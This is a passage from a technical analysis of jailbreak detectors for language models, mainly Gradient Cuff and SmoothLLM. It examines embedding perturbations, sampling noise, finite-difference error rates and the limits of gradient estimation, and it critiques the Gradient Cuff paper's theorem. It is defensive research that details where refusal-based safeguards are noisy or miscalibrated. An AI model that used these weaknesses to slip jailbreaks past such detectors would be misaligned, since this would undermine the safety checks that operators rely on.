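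Whether 1.28 is a large shift depends on how long the embeddings are. *Traveling Words* (2023) reports an average length of 3.959 for the token embeddings of a model with 768 dimensions. A shift of 1.28 would be 32% of that length. LLaMA-2's embeddings may be longer or shorter. If their entries were typically about 0.02 in size, the perturbation would be as long as the embedding. An operator can compute the average length from the model's embedding table.

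The relative size matters because LLaMA-2 normalizes the input to every attention component, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens (*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, 2024). This normalization, called RMSnorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so the first attention component receives the embedding's direction but not its length. A random shift is nearly perpendicular to the embedding. A shift 32% as long as the embedding therefore turns it by about 18 degrees, and one of equal length turns it by 45 degrees. The same μ could disturb one model much more than another.

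The perturbed prompt also corresponds to no text. LLaMA-2 has only 32,000 token embeddings, and randomly shifting one will almost certainly not produce another. The model was never trained on such inputs, so it might refuse because the input is unfamiliar, not because the request is harmful. Lin and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because noise didn't make their model refuse benign prompts. Still, a steep φ_μ doesn't show that rewording the prompt would bring the refusal back, since no user could type the inputs that the detector tested.

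### Edits to characters and words

A detector can edit the text instead, which avoids artificial embeddings and does not require access to the embedding layer. Hu and colleagues note that only the developer of a closed model has that access. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt and changes q% of the characters in each. Robey and colleagues tried inserting random characters, replacing scattered characters, and replacing one continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that agree with the majority verdict.

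The percentage q corresponds to the radius, but it can't shrink towards zero because the smallest possible perturbation is one edit. Even one edit may replace a token with a completely different one. The derivative with respect to the text therefore doesn't exist, and a detector can measure only the change in the refusal rate after a given number of edits.

Robey and colleagues' mathematical model shows how much the number of edits matters. Their Llama 2 attack prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the adversarial suffix. At q = 5%, SmoothLLM replaces eight characters chosen at random from the whole prompt. If an attack fails once two suffix characters change, their formula gives about a 99% chance that it fails on a single perturbed copy. If eight must change, the chance is below 1%, because all eight replacements must fall in the suffix.

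More edits help against the second attack but damage the request. When q was high, Robey and colleagues' model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Some judges count this reply as a successful jailbreak because it isn't a refusal. With four or fewer copies, changing 20% of the characters sometimes produced a higher measured attack success rate than changing a smaller share.

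The edits also reduce accuracy for ordinary users. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, SmoothLLM with 20 copies and q = 5% lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%. Hu and colleagues used q = 20% for SmoothLLM and tested LLaMA-2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 0.271 with SmoothLLM and 0.378 with Gradient Cuff, while random guessing would score about 0.25. Hu and colleagues think the edits also destroyed the meaning of many malicious prompts. That would explain why GPT-4 judged slightly fewer attacks on LLaMA-2 successful under SmoothLLM (1.9%) than under Gradient Cuff (2.8%), even though SmoothLLM led to fewer refusals.

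The methods differ in accuracy partly because they use their perturbed copies differently. SmoothLLM answers from an edited prompt. Gradient Cuff uses the perturbed copies only to compute its score and answers from the original, so a perturbation that destroys the meaning can make it misclassify the prompt but can't garble the answer. Robey and colleagues also tested a SmoothLLM variant that can answer from the original prompt, and this variant performed as well as the undefended model on an instruction-following benchmark.

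*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces character edits with rewrites meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. The model itself rewrites the prompt, for example by correcting the spelling, substituting synonyms, summarizing or paraphrasing. These rewrites can still change the meaning. In one case, changing the verbs to the past tense turned a request to write a film review into a phrase beginning "Wrote a detailed review".

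Rewrites also have no common measure of size. Correcting the spelling changes much of a machine-made suffix but little of a fluent role-play, whereas a summary may remove the fictional setting the role-play depends on. A detector could still count how often each rewrite makes the model refuse again. To turn that count into a slope, it would have to divide by a distance between the original and rewritten texts, and the result would depend on which distance measure the designer chose.

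## Noise from sampling a few responses

Sampling is a second source of error, in addition to the bias. Two batches of ten responses to the same prompt can easily contain different numbers of refusals, and dividing by a small radius turns a modest error in the refusal rate into a large error in the slope.

### The variance of one finite difference

The model refuses a given prompt with probability p. If we score a refusal as 0 and any other response as 1, a single score has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the model always refuses or never does. Averaging the scores of N independent responses divides the variance by N, so f(x) has variance p(1 − p)/N.

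A forward difference subtracts one such average from another. Let p₀ be the refusal probability at the original prompt and p₁ the refusal probability at the perturbed copy. The variances of independent averages add up even when we subtract the averages, and dividing the result by μ divides its variance by μ². The variance of the slope is therefore

[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (Nμ²).

Suppose the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time and the perturbation has no effect. With N = 10 and μ = 0.02, the variance is 0.32/0.004 = 80, so the standard deviation is 8.9. Slopes of 5 or 10 in either direction would be common even though the true slope is zero. For the prompt worked through by hand earlier, which the model refused in two of its first ten responses, six of the ten slopes were no larger than these. Noise alone could explain those six, but not the slopes of −30 and −40.

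With ten responses, the share f(x) can change only in steps of 0.1, so at a radius of 0.02 every slope is a multiple of 5.

The noise depends on how often the model refuses the prompt. If the perturbation has no effect, the standard deviation of the estimated slope is 2.2 for a prompt refused 1% of the time and 11.2 for one refused 50% of the time. Borderline prompts therefore produce larger slopes by chance, which also raises their gradient-norm scores.

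Halving the radius μ quadruples the variance, so the detector needs four times as many responses to keep the noise the same. Reducing μ from 0.02 to 0.002 would require 1,000 responses per point instead of ten.

### One slope at three radii

An invented example with a known slope shows how noise and bias combine. Suppose that φ changes along a line through the prompt according to

φ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(s/0.02)),

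where s is the position on the line. The curve falls smoothly from almost 1 to almost 0 and passes through 0.5 at s = 0. The prompt is at s = −0.04, where the model answers 88% of the time and the true slope is −5.25. With ten responses per point, forward differences give these results:

| Radius | Refusal rate at the copy | Average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
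| 0.002 | 13% | −5.45 | −0.20 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| 0.02 | 27% | −7.49 | −2.24 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 95% | −8.33 | −3.08 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

The total error, the square root of the mean squared error, combines the bias and the noise. At the smallest radius, the estimate has almost no bias, but it's useless because it's so noisy that a single estimate could easily be −100 or +50. At Gradient Cuff's radius of 0.02, the total error is still larger than the slope.

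The largest radius has the smallest total error, although its average estimate is the furthest from the truth. Its estimate is precise, but it measures the average slope of φ over a distance of 0.1 rather than the slope at the prompt. An even larger radius of 0.17 would reduce the total error to about 0.6, but only because φ has fallen by nearly its full 0.88 at that distance, and 0.88/0.17 happens to be close to 5.25, the size of the true slope. At a radius of 0.3, the average estimate would be −2.9.

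A detector, however, only needs to distinguish this prompt from one that doesn't respond to the perturbation. It can do this without the exact slope, as long as the average estimate is large compared with its standard deviation. The ratio is 0.07 at the smallest radius, 0.9 at 0.02 and 6.8 at 0.1. This favors a larger radius than one would use to estimate the gradient accurately, provided that the model can still interpret the perturbed prompt and doesn't start refusing benign ones.

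### The best radius for a given number of responses

For small radii, we can find the best compromise between noise and bias by calculation. Let n be the number of responses sampled at each of the two points. The forward difference has a bias of about Bμ, where B is half the second derivative, and a variance of about V/(nμ²), where V = 2p(1 − p). Its mean squared error is therefore about

B²μ² + V/(nμ²).

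The product of these two terms is B²V/n at every radius, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best radius is therefore (V/(nB²))^(1/4). At that radius the mean squared error is proportional to n^(−1/2), so the root-mean-square error is proportional to n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many responses.

A central difference has a bias proportional to μ², so it can use a larger radius and suffer less noise. Liang, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *An Efficient Finite Difference Approximation via a Double Sample-Recycling Approach*, give its best radius as

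(σ²/(4nB²))^(1/6),

where σ² is the variance of a single response and B is now a sixth of the third derivative. The total error is then proportional to n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many responses.

Both rates are slower than the n^(−1/2) of an ordinary average, whose error halves with four times the data. Fox and Glynn (1989) showed in *Replication Schemes for Limiting Expectations* that some natural simulation estimators converge more slowly than this because they must reduce bias as well as noise. Lam and colleagues' work on balancing the two errors builds on that result to give a general rule. If the bias is proportional to μ^q and the variance to 1/(nμ²), the best total error is proportional to n^(−q/(2q+2)). Setting q to 1 gives the forward rate, and 2 gives the central rate.

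In the example, reducing the total error to a tenth of the true slope would take about 110,000 responses at each of two points with forward differences, and about 760 at each with central differences. Even 760 is far too many for a detector that tests each prompt before answering it.

These rates also assume that the designer shrinks the radius as n grows, but Gradient Cuff's radius is fixed at 0.02. Extra responses would reduce its noise at the ordinary n^(−1/2) rate, but in the example the total error would never fall below the bias of 2.24.

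With only ten responses per point, the formulas are rough guides. They give a best radius of about 0.04 for both methods, where the actual total error is about 6.4 for forward differences and 2.2 for central ones. The table shows a smaller forward error at 0.1 because the bias of a bounded function levels off, whereas in the formula it keeps growing in proportion to μ.

An operator also can't compute the best radius without knowing B and σ². Liang and colleagues point out that estimating these constants is harder than estimating the slope, since B involves higher derivatives. Their method repeatedly resamples a set of pilot samples to estimate how bias and noise depend on the radius, then reuses the pilot samples in the final estimate. A detector would have to do this separately for every prompt, because the curve and the refusal rate vary between prompts, so any single radius will be too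 small for some and too large for others.

### No better way to combine independent responses

Lam, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations*, proved that no other choice of points or weights can beat these rates in the worst case for a function of one variable. They considered every estimator that samples a function at chosen points and takes a weighted sum of the results, and compared the largest mean squared error each could have, given limits on the noise and on how far the function can depart from its second-order Taylor expansion.

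The weights must add up to zero, because otherwise a large constant function could make the error arbitrarily large. The estimator must also return the right slope for every straight line. For any points and weights that meet both conditions, some function within the limits has remaining errors that all shift the estimate in the same direction. The central difference with the right radius has the smallest worst-case error. Nonlinear estimators could do better, but only by a constant factor, so they can't improve on the n^(−1/3) rate either.

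The proof covers estimators that use no information about how the model produces its outputs. Zazanis and Suri (1993), in *Convergence Rates of Finite-Difference Sensitivity Estimates for Stochastic Systems*, found that direct methods, which do use such information, converge faster than the best finite differences when they apply. One direct method is the likelihood ratio method. For a language model, it weights refusal flags by gradients of log probabilities, which a developer with full access could compute.

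That alternative is also noisy. Haugh's lecture slides on pricing financial contracts, *Estimating the Greeks*, show that the variance of the weight can grow in proportion to the number of random steps in a simulation. A response of several hundred tokens has several hundred random steps, so the faster rate might not help much at small sample sizes.

### Common random numbers

The variance formula assumes that responses to the original and perturbed prompts are independent. Simulation researchers often make them dependent on purpose. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, analyse the practice of running two systems with the same stream of random numbers. For two random outputs X and Y,

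Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and low together. If shared random numbers make it positive, the last term reduces the noise.

Haugh distinguishes three cases by how fast the variance of X − Y shrinks with the step μ between the systems. With independent runs, it doesn't shrink. With common random numbers, it usually shrinks in proportion to μ, or to μ² if each run's output also changes continuously with the input. Estimating the slope divides this variance by μ², so the slope's variance is proportional to 1/μ² with independent runs and usually to 1/μ with common random numbers, but stays bounded as μ shrinks in the continuous case.

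Anderson (2012), in *An Efficient Finite Difference Method for Parameter Sensitivities*, obtained a variance proportional to 1/μ for models of chemical reactions, in which the number of molecules jumps by whole units. In a simple illustration, one process jumps at an average rate of 13.1 and another at 13. Both use the same jumps generated at rate 13, and the faster one adds separate jumps at rate 0.1. They therefore share about 99.2% of their jumps, so their difference contains very little noise. Balancing a variance proportional to 1/μ against the bias of a central difference gives a total error proportional to n^(−2/5).

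If outputs vary smoothly, the noise can stay bounded as the radius shrinks. L'Ecuyer and Perron (1994), in *On the Convergence Rates of IPA and FDC Derivative Estimators*, showed that in that case both forward and central differences with common random numbers reach the ordinary n^(−1/2) convergence rate, provided that the radius shrinks fast enough.

| Method | Total error proportional to | Responses needed to halve the error | Responses needed to cut it to a tenth |
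|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, independent runs | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | 10,000 times as many |
| Central, independent runs | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Central, common random numbers, outputs that jump | n^(−2/5) | about 5.7 times | about 316 times |
| Common random numbers, outputs that vary smoothly | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |

The same exponents appear in stochastic approximation, the theory of optimizing a function from noisy measurements. In 1952, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proposed a method that repeatedly estimates a slope by a central difference and takes a step along it. Here the error is the distance from the optimum after n steps, and without common random numbers it shrinks at best as n^(−1/3). Dai (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Finite Difference Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, showed that common random numbers improve this rate to at least n^(−2/5), and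 to n^(−1/2) for a large class of functions.

Simulations come close to these theoretical rates. Anderson and Ma (2026), in *A general-purpose multi-path stacked coupling for stochastic reaction networks*, simulated a network of chemical reactions and repeated each estimation 500 times. For independent runs, the measured exponents were −0.23 with forward differences and −0.33 with central ones, against theoretical values of −0.25 and −0.33. With their method of sharing randomness, the exponent for central differences was −0.39, against a theoretical −0.40. They also tried a four-point formula with even less bias. Its error fell faster as the number of runs grew, but was slightly larger than the two-point formula's over the range they tested. There is even less reason to use complicated formulas in a detector that has only a few dozen responses.

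### Shared seeds in text generation

Using common random numbers with a language model would mean sampling responses to both prompts with the same seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its sequence of random numbers. To choose a token, the program can lay the probabilities of all tokens end to end between 0 and 1, draw a random number in that range, and pick the token whose segment contains it.

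Suppose the original prompt has a 60% chance of producing an opening word that leads to a refusal and a 40% chance of producing "Sure", while the perturbed copy has chances of 65% and 35%. If the same random number is used to sample both opening words, both prompts lead to a refusal when the number is below 0.60 and to an answer when it is above 0.65, so the outcomes differ in 5% of runs. With independent random numbers, they would differ in 47% of runs, and the variance of the difference would be nearly ten times as large.

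This example is the best case, because a single token decides the outcome. In longer responses, the two texts can diverge at any token, including one that has nothing to do with refusal. If they had a 1% chance of diverging at each token, about 40% of pairs would have diverged after 50 tokens. Once they diverge, the model samples from different probabilities in each text, so the same random number no longer tends to select the same word.

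Glasserman and Yao's main practical advice is to check what happens when events change order. Their guarantees for queues and similar systems require that such a change doesn't alter which events can happen next. Text doesn't meet this condition, because one different word can change the probabilities of all later words. Anderson and Ma mention a similar problem with an older way of sharing randomness in chemical models, where the two simulations can drift apart until the method performs little better than independent runs.

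The layout of the tokens also matters. If the perturbation makes one token more likely, it shifts the stretches of all the tokens that follow it in the layout, and the same random number may land on an unrelated word. Anderson and Ma solved this problem for reactions by reserving a fixed strip for each reaction, wide enough for every simulation. A text sampler could probably do something similar with tokens, but it would still have to deal with texts that have already diverged.

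The refusal flag also limits the gain. It is either 0 or 1, so if φ changes by Δ, the flags of the two responses must differ in at least a share |Δ| of pairs. The variance of their difference is therefore at least |Δ|(1 − |Δ|), however well the seeds work. For a small step this bound is proportional to μ, so a detector that uses refusal flags can't reach the smooth case in the last row of the table. Haugh gives a financial example with the same property, a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level and nothing otherwise.

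In the logistic example, perfectly shared randomness would reduce the standard deviation from 73.9 to 16.4 at a radius of 0.002 and from 8.7 to 5.6 at 0.02, but would hardly change it at 0.1. The method helps most at small radii, but the estimate there is too noisy to be useful even with the improvement. At Gradient Cuff's radius of 0.02, it could at best reduce the noise as much as collecting about 2.4 times as many independent responses. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the perturbation moves every token embedding by about 1.28 units and the two texts may diverge early.

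A detector could use a graded measure instead of the flag, such as the total probability the model assigns to apologetic opening words. This probability changes smoothly with the embeddings and needs no sampling. But it would miss refusals that begin later in the response, and it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

### How much refusals vary in practice

The size of the noise depends on how many prompts have refusal probabilities well away from 0 and 1. Larsen provides some evidence for plain harmful requests. He gave 876 of them, taken from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses in total. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The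 table shows the share of requests whose label was not the same for all five seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Gradient Cuff samples at a temperature of 0.6, so the row for 0.7 is the closest match. These figures probably understate how many requests have uncertain outcomes, because five seeds often miss a rare outcome. A request with a refusal probability of 95% would get the same label with all five seeds about 77% of the time. However, some changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. Over all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of requests changed label on average. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted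 it as refusal.

Labels were less stable for requests that the models complied with more often, as one would expect from p(1 − p) when the models refuse most requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text had by far the least stable labels, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same verdict. Larsen didn't test jailbreaks, but labels for a jailbreak that works only part of the time should be at least as noisy as those for a borderline plain request.

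### Sampling, hardware and judge errors

At temperature 0, 5 to 12% of requests still changed label, even though the model always picks the most probable token and the seed should make no difference. Larsen compared the responses and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. He attributes the differences mainly to how graphics processors round intermediate results, which can vary from run to run when they process many requests together. A tiny rounding difference is enough to change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens, and the texts differ from that point on.

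Because of this hardware variation, the same prompt can produce different texts even without random sampling, so using the same seed can't guarantee that two runs of a prompt will match. An operator can switch on stricter settings that make the calculations repeatable.

The judge, Claude, also made errors. Among the requests for which all five responses were identical, it still gave inconsistent labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0. If it was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for about 50 of the 81. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made it less consistent. The temperature-0 row therefore gives only an upper limit on how often the hardware changed the model's decision in this experiment.

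Sampling noise is unavoidable at any temperature above zero, and setting the temperature to zero to remove it would turn φ into a step function. Hardware variation adds to the randomness of each response, but the variance formula already includes it if p is the refusal rate on the operator's own machines. Gradient Cuff has no random judge error because its keyword rule always gives the same text the same label, though that label may be wrong.

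Replacing the keyword rule with a language model judge would give a detector more meaningful labels but also more noise. Suppose the judge reverses 2% of labels at random. A harmless prompt that the model always answers would then appear to have a refusal probability of 2%, and with ten responses per point and a radius of 0.02, its slopes would have a standard deviation of about 3.1 instead of zero. The same errors would also reduce every true slope by 4%.

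## Why a few random directions cannot recover a gradient

The errors discussed so far affect the slope along a single direction. Gradient Cuff combines ten such slopes into an estimate of a gradient with 4,096 entries, and that estimate would be poor even if every slope were exact.

### What ten directions leave out

Walking north across a hillside shows how steeply the ground rises to the north, but not how it slopes to the east. Measuring φ along ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions leaves out much more. If φ is linear near the prompt, the ten measurements depend only on the part of the gradient that lies in the ten-dimensional subspace spanned by those directions, so they give no information about the part in the other 4,086 dimensions.

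On average, a random ten-dimensional subspace captures 10/4,096 of the gradient's squared length, or 0.24%, so the captured part is about 5% as long as the gradient. Gradient Cuff builds its estimate from this part alone. For the estimate to be right on average over many draws, it has to scale the captured part up about 410 times, which makes the estimate about 20 times as long as the gradient. The estimate also points about 87 degrees away from the gradient.

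*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* shows that, for a linear function without noise, the average squared error is exactly (d + 1)/P times the squared length of the gradient. With d = 4,096 and P = 10, the typical error is about 20 times the gradient's length. An estimate of zero would have an error of exactly one gradient length, so it would be about 20 times more accurate. Shrinking the estimate by the best factor still leaves an error of 99.9% of the gradient's length.

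A detector needs only the gradient's length, which is easier to estimate than its direction. But Hu and colleagues justify their score as an approximation to the gradient itself, so the number of directions this approximation needs matters.

### How many directions are enough

Berahas, Cao, Choromanski and Scheinberg, who derived that error formula, call an estimate accurate if

‖g(x) − ∇φ(x)‖ ≤ θ‖∇φ(x)‖

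for some θ below 1. With θ = 0.5, for example, the error can be at most half the gradient's length. They chose this condition because it guarantees that a small enough step against g(x) reduces φ, which is what an optimizer needs.

Forward differences along the coordinate axes can meet the condition with d directions, or 4,096 here. For random Gaussian directions, their simplified bound is

36d/(δθ²) + (3d + 24)/(16δ),

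where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 5.9 million directions. A more careful version of the bound gives about 1.5 million. They also analyse random directions of equal length, drawn from the surface of a sphere. The table uses the more careful bounds:

| Directions | Enough for 90% confidence | Enough for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate axes | 4,096 | 4,096 |
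| Gaussian | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| Sphere | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. In 4,096 dimensions, Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length, so the last two methods are almost identical. The tenfold gap between their numbers at 99% confidence arises because their proofs use different inequalities to bound the chance of a large error.

The number of directions necessary still grows linearly with d. For a linear function without noise, Berahas et al. proved that the condition fails with probability at least δ unless P exceeds (1 − 2√δ)(d + 1)/θ². For the values above, that is about 6,000 directions, or 600 times as many as Gradient Cuff uses. They consider even this lower bound weak. In 10,000 simulated trials with a linear function of 32 variables, 128 directions brought the error below half the gradient's length only about half the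 time. The error formula agrees with this result and gives about 16,400 directions for 4,096 dimensions.

Sampling noise further increases the number of directions needed. Suppose φ is locally linear with a gradient of length 5, and the model refuses about half the time. At a radius of 0.02, a random step typically changes the refusal rate by ten percentage points. With ten responses per point, each estimated slope has a noise variance of about 125. Reducing the typical error to half the gradient's length would take about 98,000 directions, or 980,000 responses, compared with the 110 responses Gradient Cuff uses.

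The conditions for the formal guarantees are even harder to meet, because the gradient must be large compared with the noise. Let ε_f be the largest error in any measured function value. For Gaussian directions, the gradient's length must be at least 6d√(Lε_f)/θ, where L is again the limit on how fast the gradient changes. But the gradient of φ can't be longer than √L, so the guarantee can hold only if ε_f is at most θ²/(36d²), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ here. No detector could measure a refusal rate that precisely by sampling. Coordinate differences tolerate an error of about 0.000015, but achieving that would still require around a billion responses per point for a prompt that the model refuses half the time.

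### Limits for any estimator

A better formula can't remove the dependence on dimension. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (Alabdulkareem and Honorio, 2020) proves that any method for estimating a gradient from T noisy function values has a worst-case error of at least c√(d/T), where c is a constant and the error is the sum of the absolute errors in the gradient's d entries. T must therefore grow at least in proportion to d to keep this error constant.

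The constant in Alabdulkareem and Honorio's proof is about 0.0035, and for 4,096 dimensions and 110 samples the bound is only about 0.02, which rules out very little. The construction behind the bound is more informative. It uses a large set of candidate gradients whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. Any two candidates differ in at least a quarter of their signs. An accurate enough estimate would identify the true candidate, so the samples must contain enough information to tell all the candidates apart.

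In 4,096 dimensions, the set contains more than 10¹⁷¹ candidates. Any two are at least as far apart as each one is long, so an estimate can be less than half that length away from only one of them. Gradient Cuff uses a count of zero to ten refusals at each of eleven points, which allows 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, combinations. For any given ten directions, Gradient Cuff or any other formula that uses the same counts can therefore return at most 285 billion different vectors, so it must fail for almost every candidate.

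This argument assumes that the gradient could point almost anywhere. If a designer knew that it lay in a particular 20-dimensional subspace, drawing directions only from that subspace would reduce the number needed from 16,400 to 84. *AGZO* (2026) applies this idea to fine-tuning language models without backpropagation. It uses the model's activations to choose a small subspace that is likely to contain much of the gradient, and its analysis shows that the resulting estimates align better with the true gradient than those from unrestricted random directions. However, those gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and the refusal gradient with respect to a prompt's embeddings may not have a similar structure. Even if it did, Gradient Cuff wouldn't benefit, because it draws its directions from all 4,096 dimensions.

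### Why two evaluations per step are enough for optimization

Optimizers often succeed with fewer directions than Gradient Cuff uses. The natural extension of Kiefer and Wolfowitz's method to d variables estimates a slope along every coordinate, which takes 2d evaluations per step. In 1992, Spall proposed simultaneous perturbation, which moves all the variables at once along a random direction and needs only two evaluations per step for any d. Researchers now use this method to fine-tune language models, as *ConMeZO* (2025) describes.

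With one direction per step and exact slopes, the part of each step perpendicular to the gradient is typically about 64 times as large as the part along it. Over many steps, the perpendicular parts point in random directions and largely cancel, while the parts along the gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same for k steps, the error in the total movement would be about √(d/k) of the movement along the gradient, or about 10% after 410,000 steps. The optimizer has to take very small steps so that it doesn't stray too far before the errors cancel.

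*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) analyzes convex functions of d variables, which have no separate local minima. After k steps with two function evaluations each, the function value at the final answer exceeds the minimum by at most an amount proportional to √(d/k), compared with √(1/k) for a method that observes gradients. The optimizer without gradients therefore needs about d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The paper also proves that no algorithm limited to these evaluations can do better by more than a constant factor.

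Optimizing without gradients also takes more function evaluations when the function values are exact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Nesterov's work, puts the increase at a factor of d. An optimizer can spread these extra evaluations over its whole run without having an accurate gradient at any step. If it instead uses about d directions at each step, Duchi and colleagues' result shows that it converges nearly as fast per step as it would with full gradients, because it is essentially estimating the gradient each time.

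A detector has only one estimate per prompt, so the optimization rates don't apply to it. Two further differences also work against it.

Duchi and colleagues assume that both evaluations in a pair use the same random sample, as with common random numbers. They show that with only one evaluation per sample, the number of steps can grow with d² instead of d. Gradient Cuff samples every response independently, so its noise is closer to this harder case.

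Second, an optimizer can tolerate errors proportional to the gradient. Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026) explain in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* that such errors shrink as the optimizer approaches a minimum, where the gradient is zero, whereas errors of a fixed size limit the accuracy it can reach. The error from unseen directions is proportional to the gradient, so it shrinks near a minimum. But a detector examines a fixed prompt, where the error stays about 20 times as large as the gradient.

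Optimizers and detectors also use different parts of the estimate. *AGZO* points out that an optimizer can correct the estimate's length through its step size, so the direction matters most, but the detector Gradient Cuff uses only the length. Good results in optimization are therefore weak evidence that the same estimate will work in a detector.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Hu and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for the single estimate that Gradient Cuff makes. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between g(x) and ∇φ(x) is at most ε, where ε is Ω(1/√P) and δ is Ω(1/N + 1/P). They conclude that larger N and P reduce the error. But Ω normally denotes a lower bound, and their footnote defines it as one. Read literally, the theorem limits how small ε and δ can be but does not show that they ever become small.

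The proof contains an actual upper bound. It assumes that L is finite and that the measured refusal rate is within ε_f of the true one. The error is then at most

√d·L·μ + r + √d·ε_f/μ,

provided that

P ≥ (3d/(δ_g r²)) · (3‖∇φ(x)‖² + (L²μ²/4)(d + 2)(d + 4) + 4ε_f²/μ²),

where δ_g is the allowed probability of drawing a bad set of directions. The three terms respond differently to extra model calls:

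| Term | Source of the error | Effect of more directions | Effect of more responses per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| √d·L·μ | Curvature of φ | None | None |
| r | Limited number of directions | Shrinks | Shrinks slightly or not at all if curvature dominates |
| √d·ε_f/μ | Sampling noise | None | Shrinks |

At a fixed radius, the total bound therefore can't fall in proportion to 1/√P.

For a prompt with p = 0.5, we can put numbers on the noise term. Hu and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that f(x) misses φ(x) by ε_f or more to p(1 − p)/(Nε_f²). With N = 10 and 90% confidence, this gives ε_f = 0.5. The guarantee is empty, because f(x) always lies between 0 and 1 and so can't be more than 0.5 away from a true value of 0.5. The noise term is then

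64 × 0.5/0.02 = 1,600.

The largest averaged score that Gradient Cuff can produce is only about 1,012, and the smoothed gradient can't be longer than 19.9. Chebyshev's inequality is loose, but even exact binomial probabilities give ε_f = 0.3 and a noise term of 960, far more than the smoothed gradient's maximum length. Reducing the noise term to 10, about half that maximum, would require 256,000 responses per point by Chebyshev's inequality.

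The term r is even larger. For a gradient of length 5, L must be at least 25. With ten directions and δ_g = 0.1, the condition on P then requires r to be about 114,000, which makes the theorem's bound more than a hundred times the highest possible score. Reducing r to half the gradient's length would take about 20 billion directions.

### Noise at the other ten points

The proof also has a gap. Hu and colleagues adapt a theorem by Berahas and co-authors that requires the noise to stay within ε_f at every point where the estimator evaluates the function. Gradient Cuff evaluates it at the original prompt and at P = 10 perturbed copies, but Hu and colleagues apply Chebyshev's inequality only at the original prompt, so their stated probability doesn't cover the noise at the copies.

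If the noise stays within ε_f with probability 90% at each of eleven independent points, the probability that it does so at all eleven is only about 31%. Adding up the failure probabilities that Chebyshev's inequality allows gives 90% confidence for all eleven together only if ε_f rises from 0.5 to about 1.66. An error in a refusal rate can't exceed 1, so that guarantee would also be uninformative.

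A correct version is possible, but N would have to increase with P. If we used Chebyshev's inequality and added the failure probabilities, N would have to grow in proportion to P + 1. With a sharper inequality for averages of 0s and 1s, N would have to grow only with the logarithm of P + 1. Either way, adding directions while keeping N fixed makes it harder for the noise condition to hold everywhere.

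The actual error is much smaller than the theorem's bound, which assumes worst-case noise. Sampling errors are random, and the estimator multiplies them by vectors pointing in different directions, so they partly cancel as P grows. For the locally linear example with a gradient of length 5 and p = 0.5, the typical error with Gradient Cuff's settings is about 250, or 50 times the length of the gradient. More directions and more responses would both reduce this error, as Hu and colleagues conclude.

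Hu and colleagues also cite, in support of the theorem, experiments in which extra model calls improved detection. Those experiments measured how often the detector refused jailbreak prompts, not how far g(x) was from the true gradient. Extra calls could improve detection by reducing noise in the scores, even if every estimate still pointed far from the true gradient's direction.

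## What the gradient-norm score measures

Gradient Cuff's score is almost exactly a fixed multiple of a much simpler quantity, the typical change in refusal rate between the original prompt and its perturbed copies. Hu and colleagues don't describe it this way, but this reading follows from their formula, and we can check it against their published scores.

### From a vector's length to a change in refusal rate

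Write Δᵢ = f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x) for the change at copy i. The averaged estimate is g(x) = Σ Δᵢuᵢ/(Pμ), and its squared length is

‖g(x)‖² = [Σ Δᵢ²‖uᵢ‖² + Σ ΔᵢΔⱼ(uᵢ·uⱼ)] / (P²μ²),

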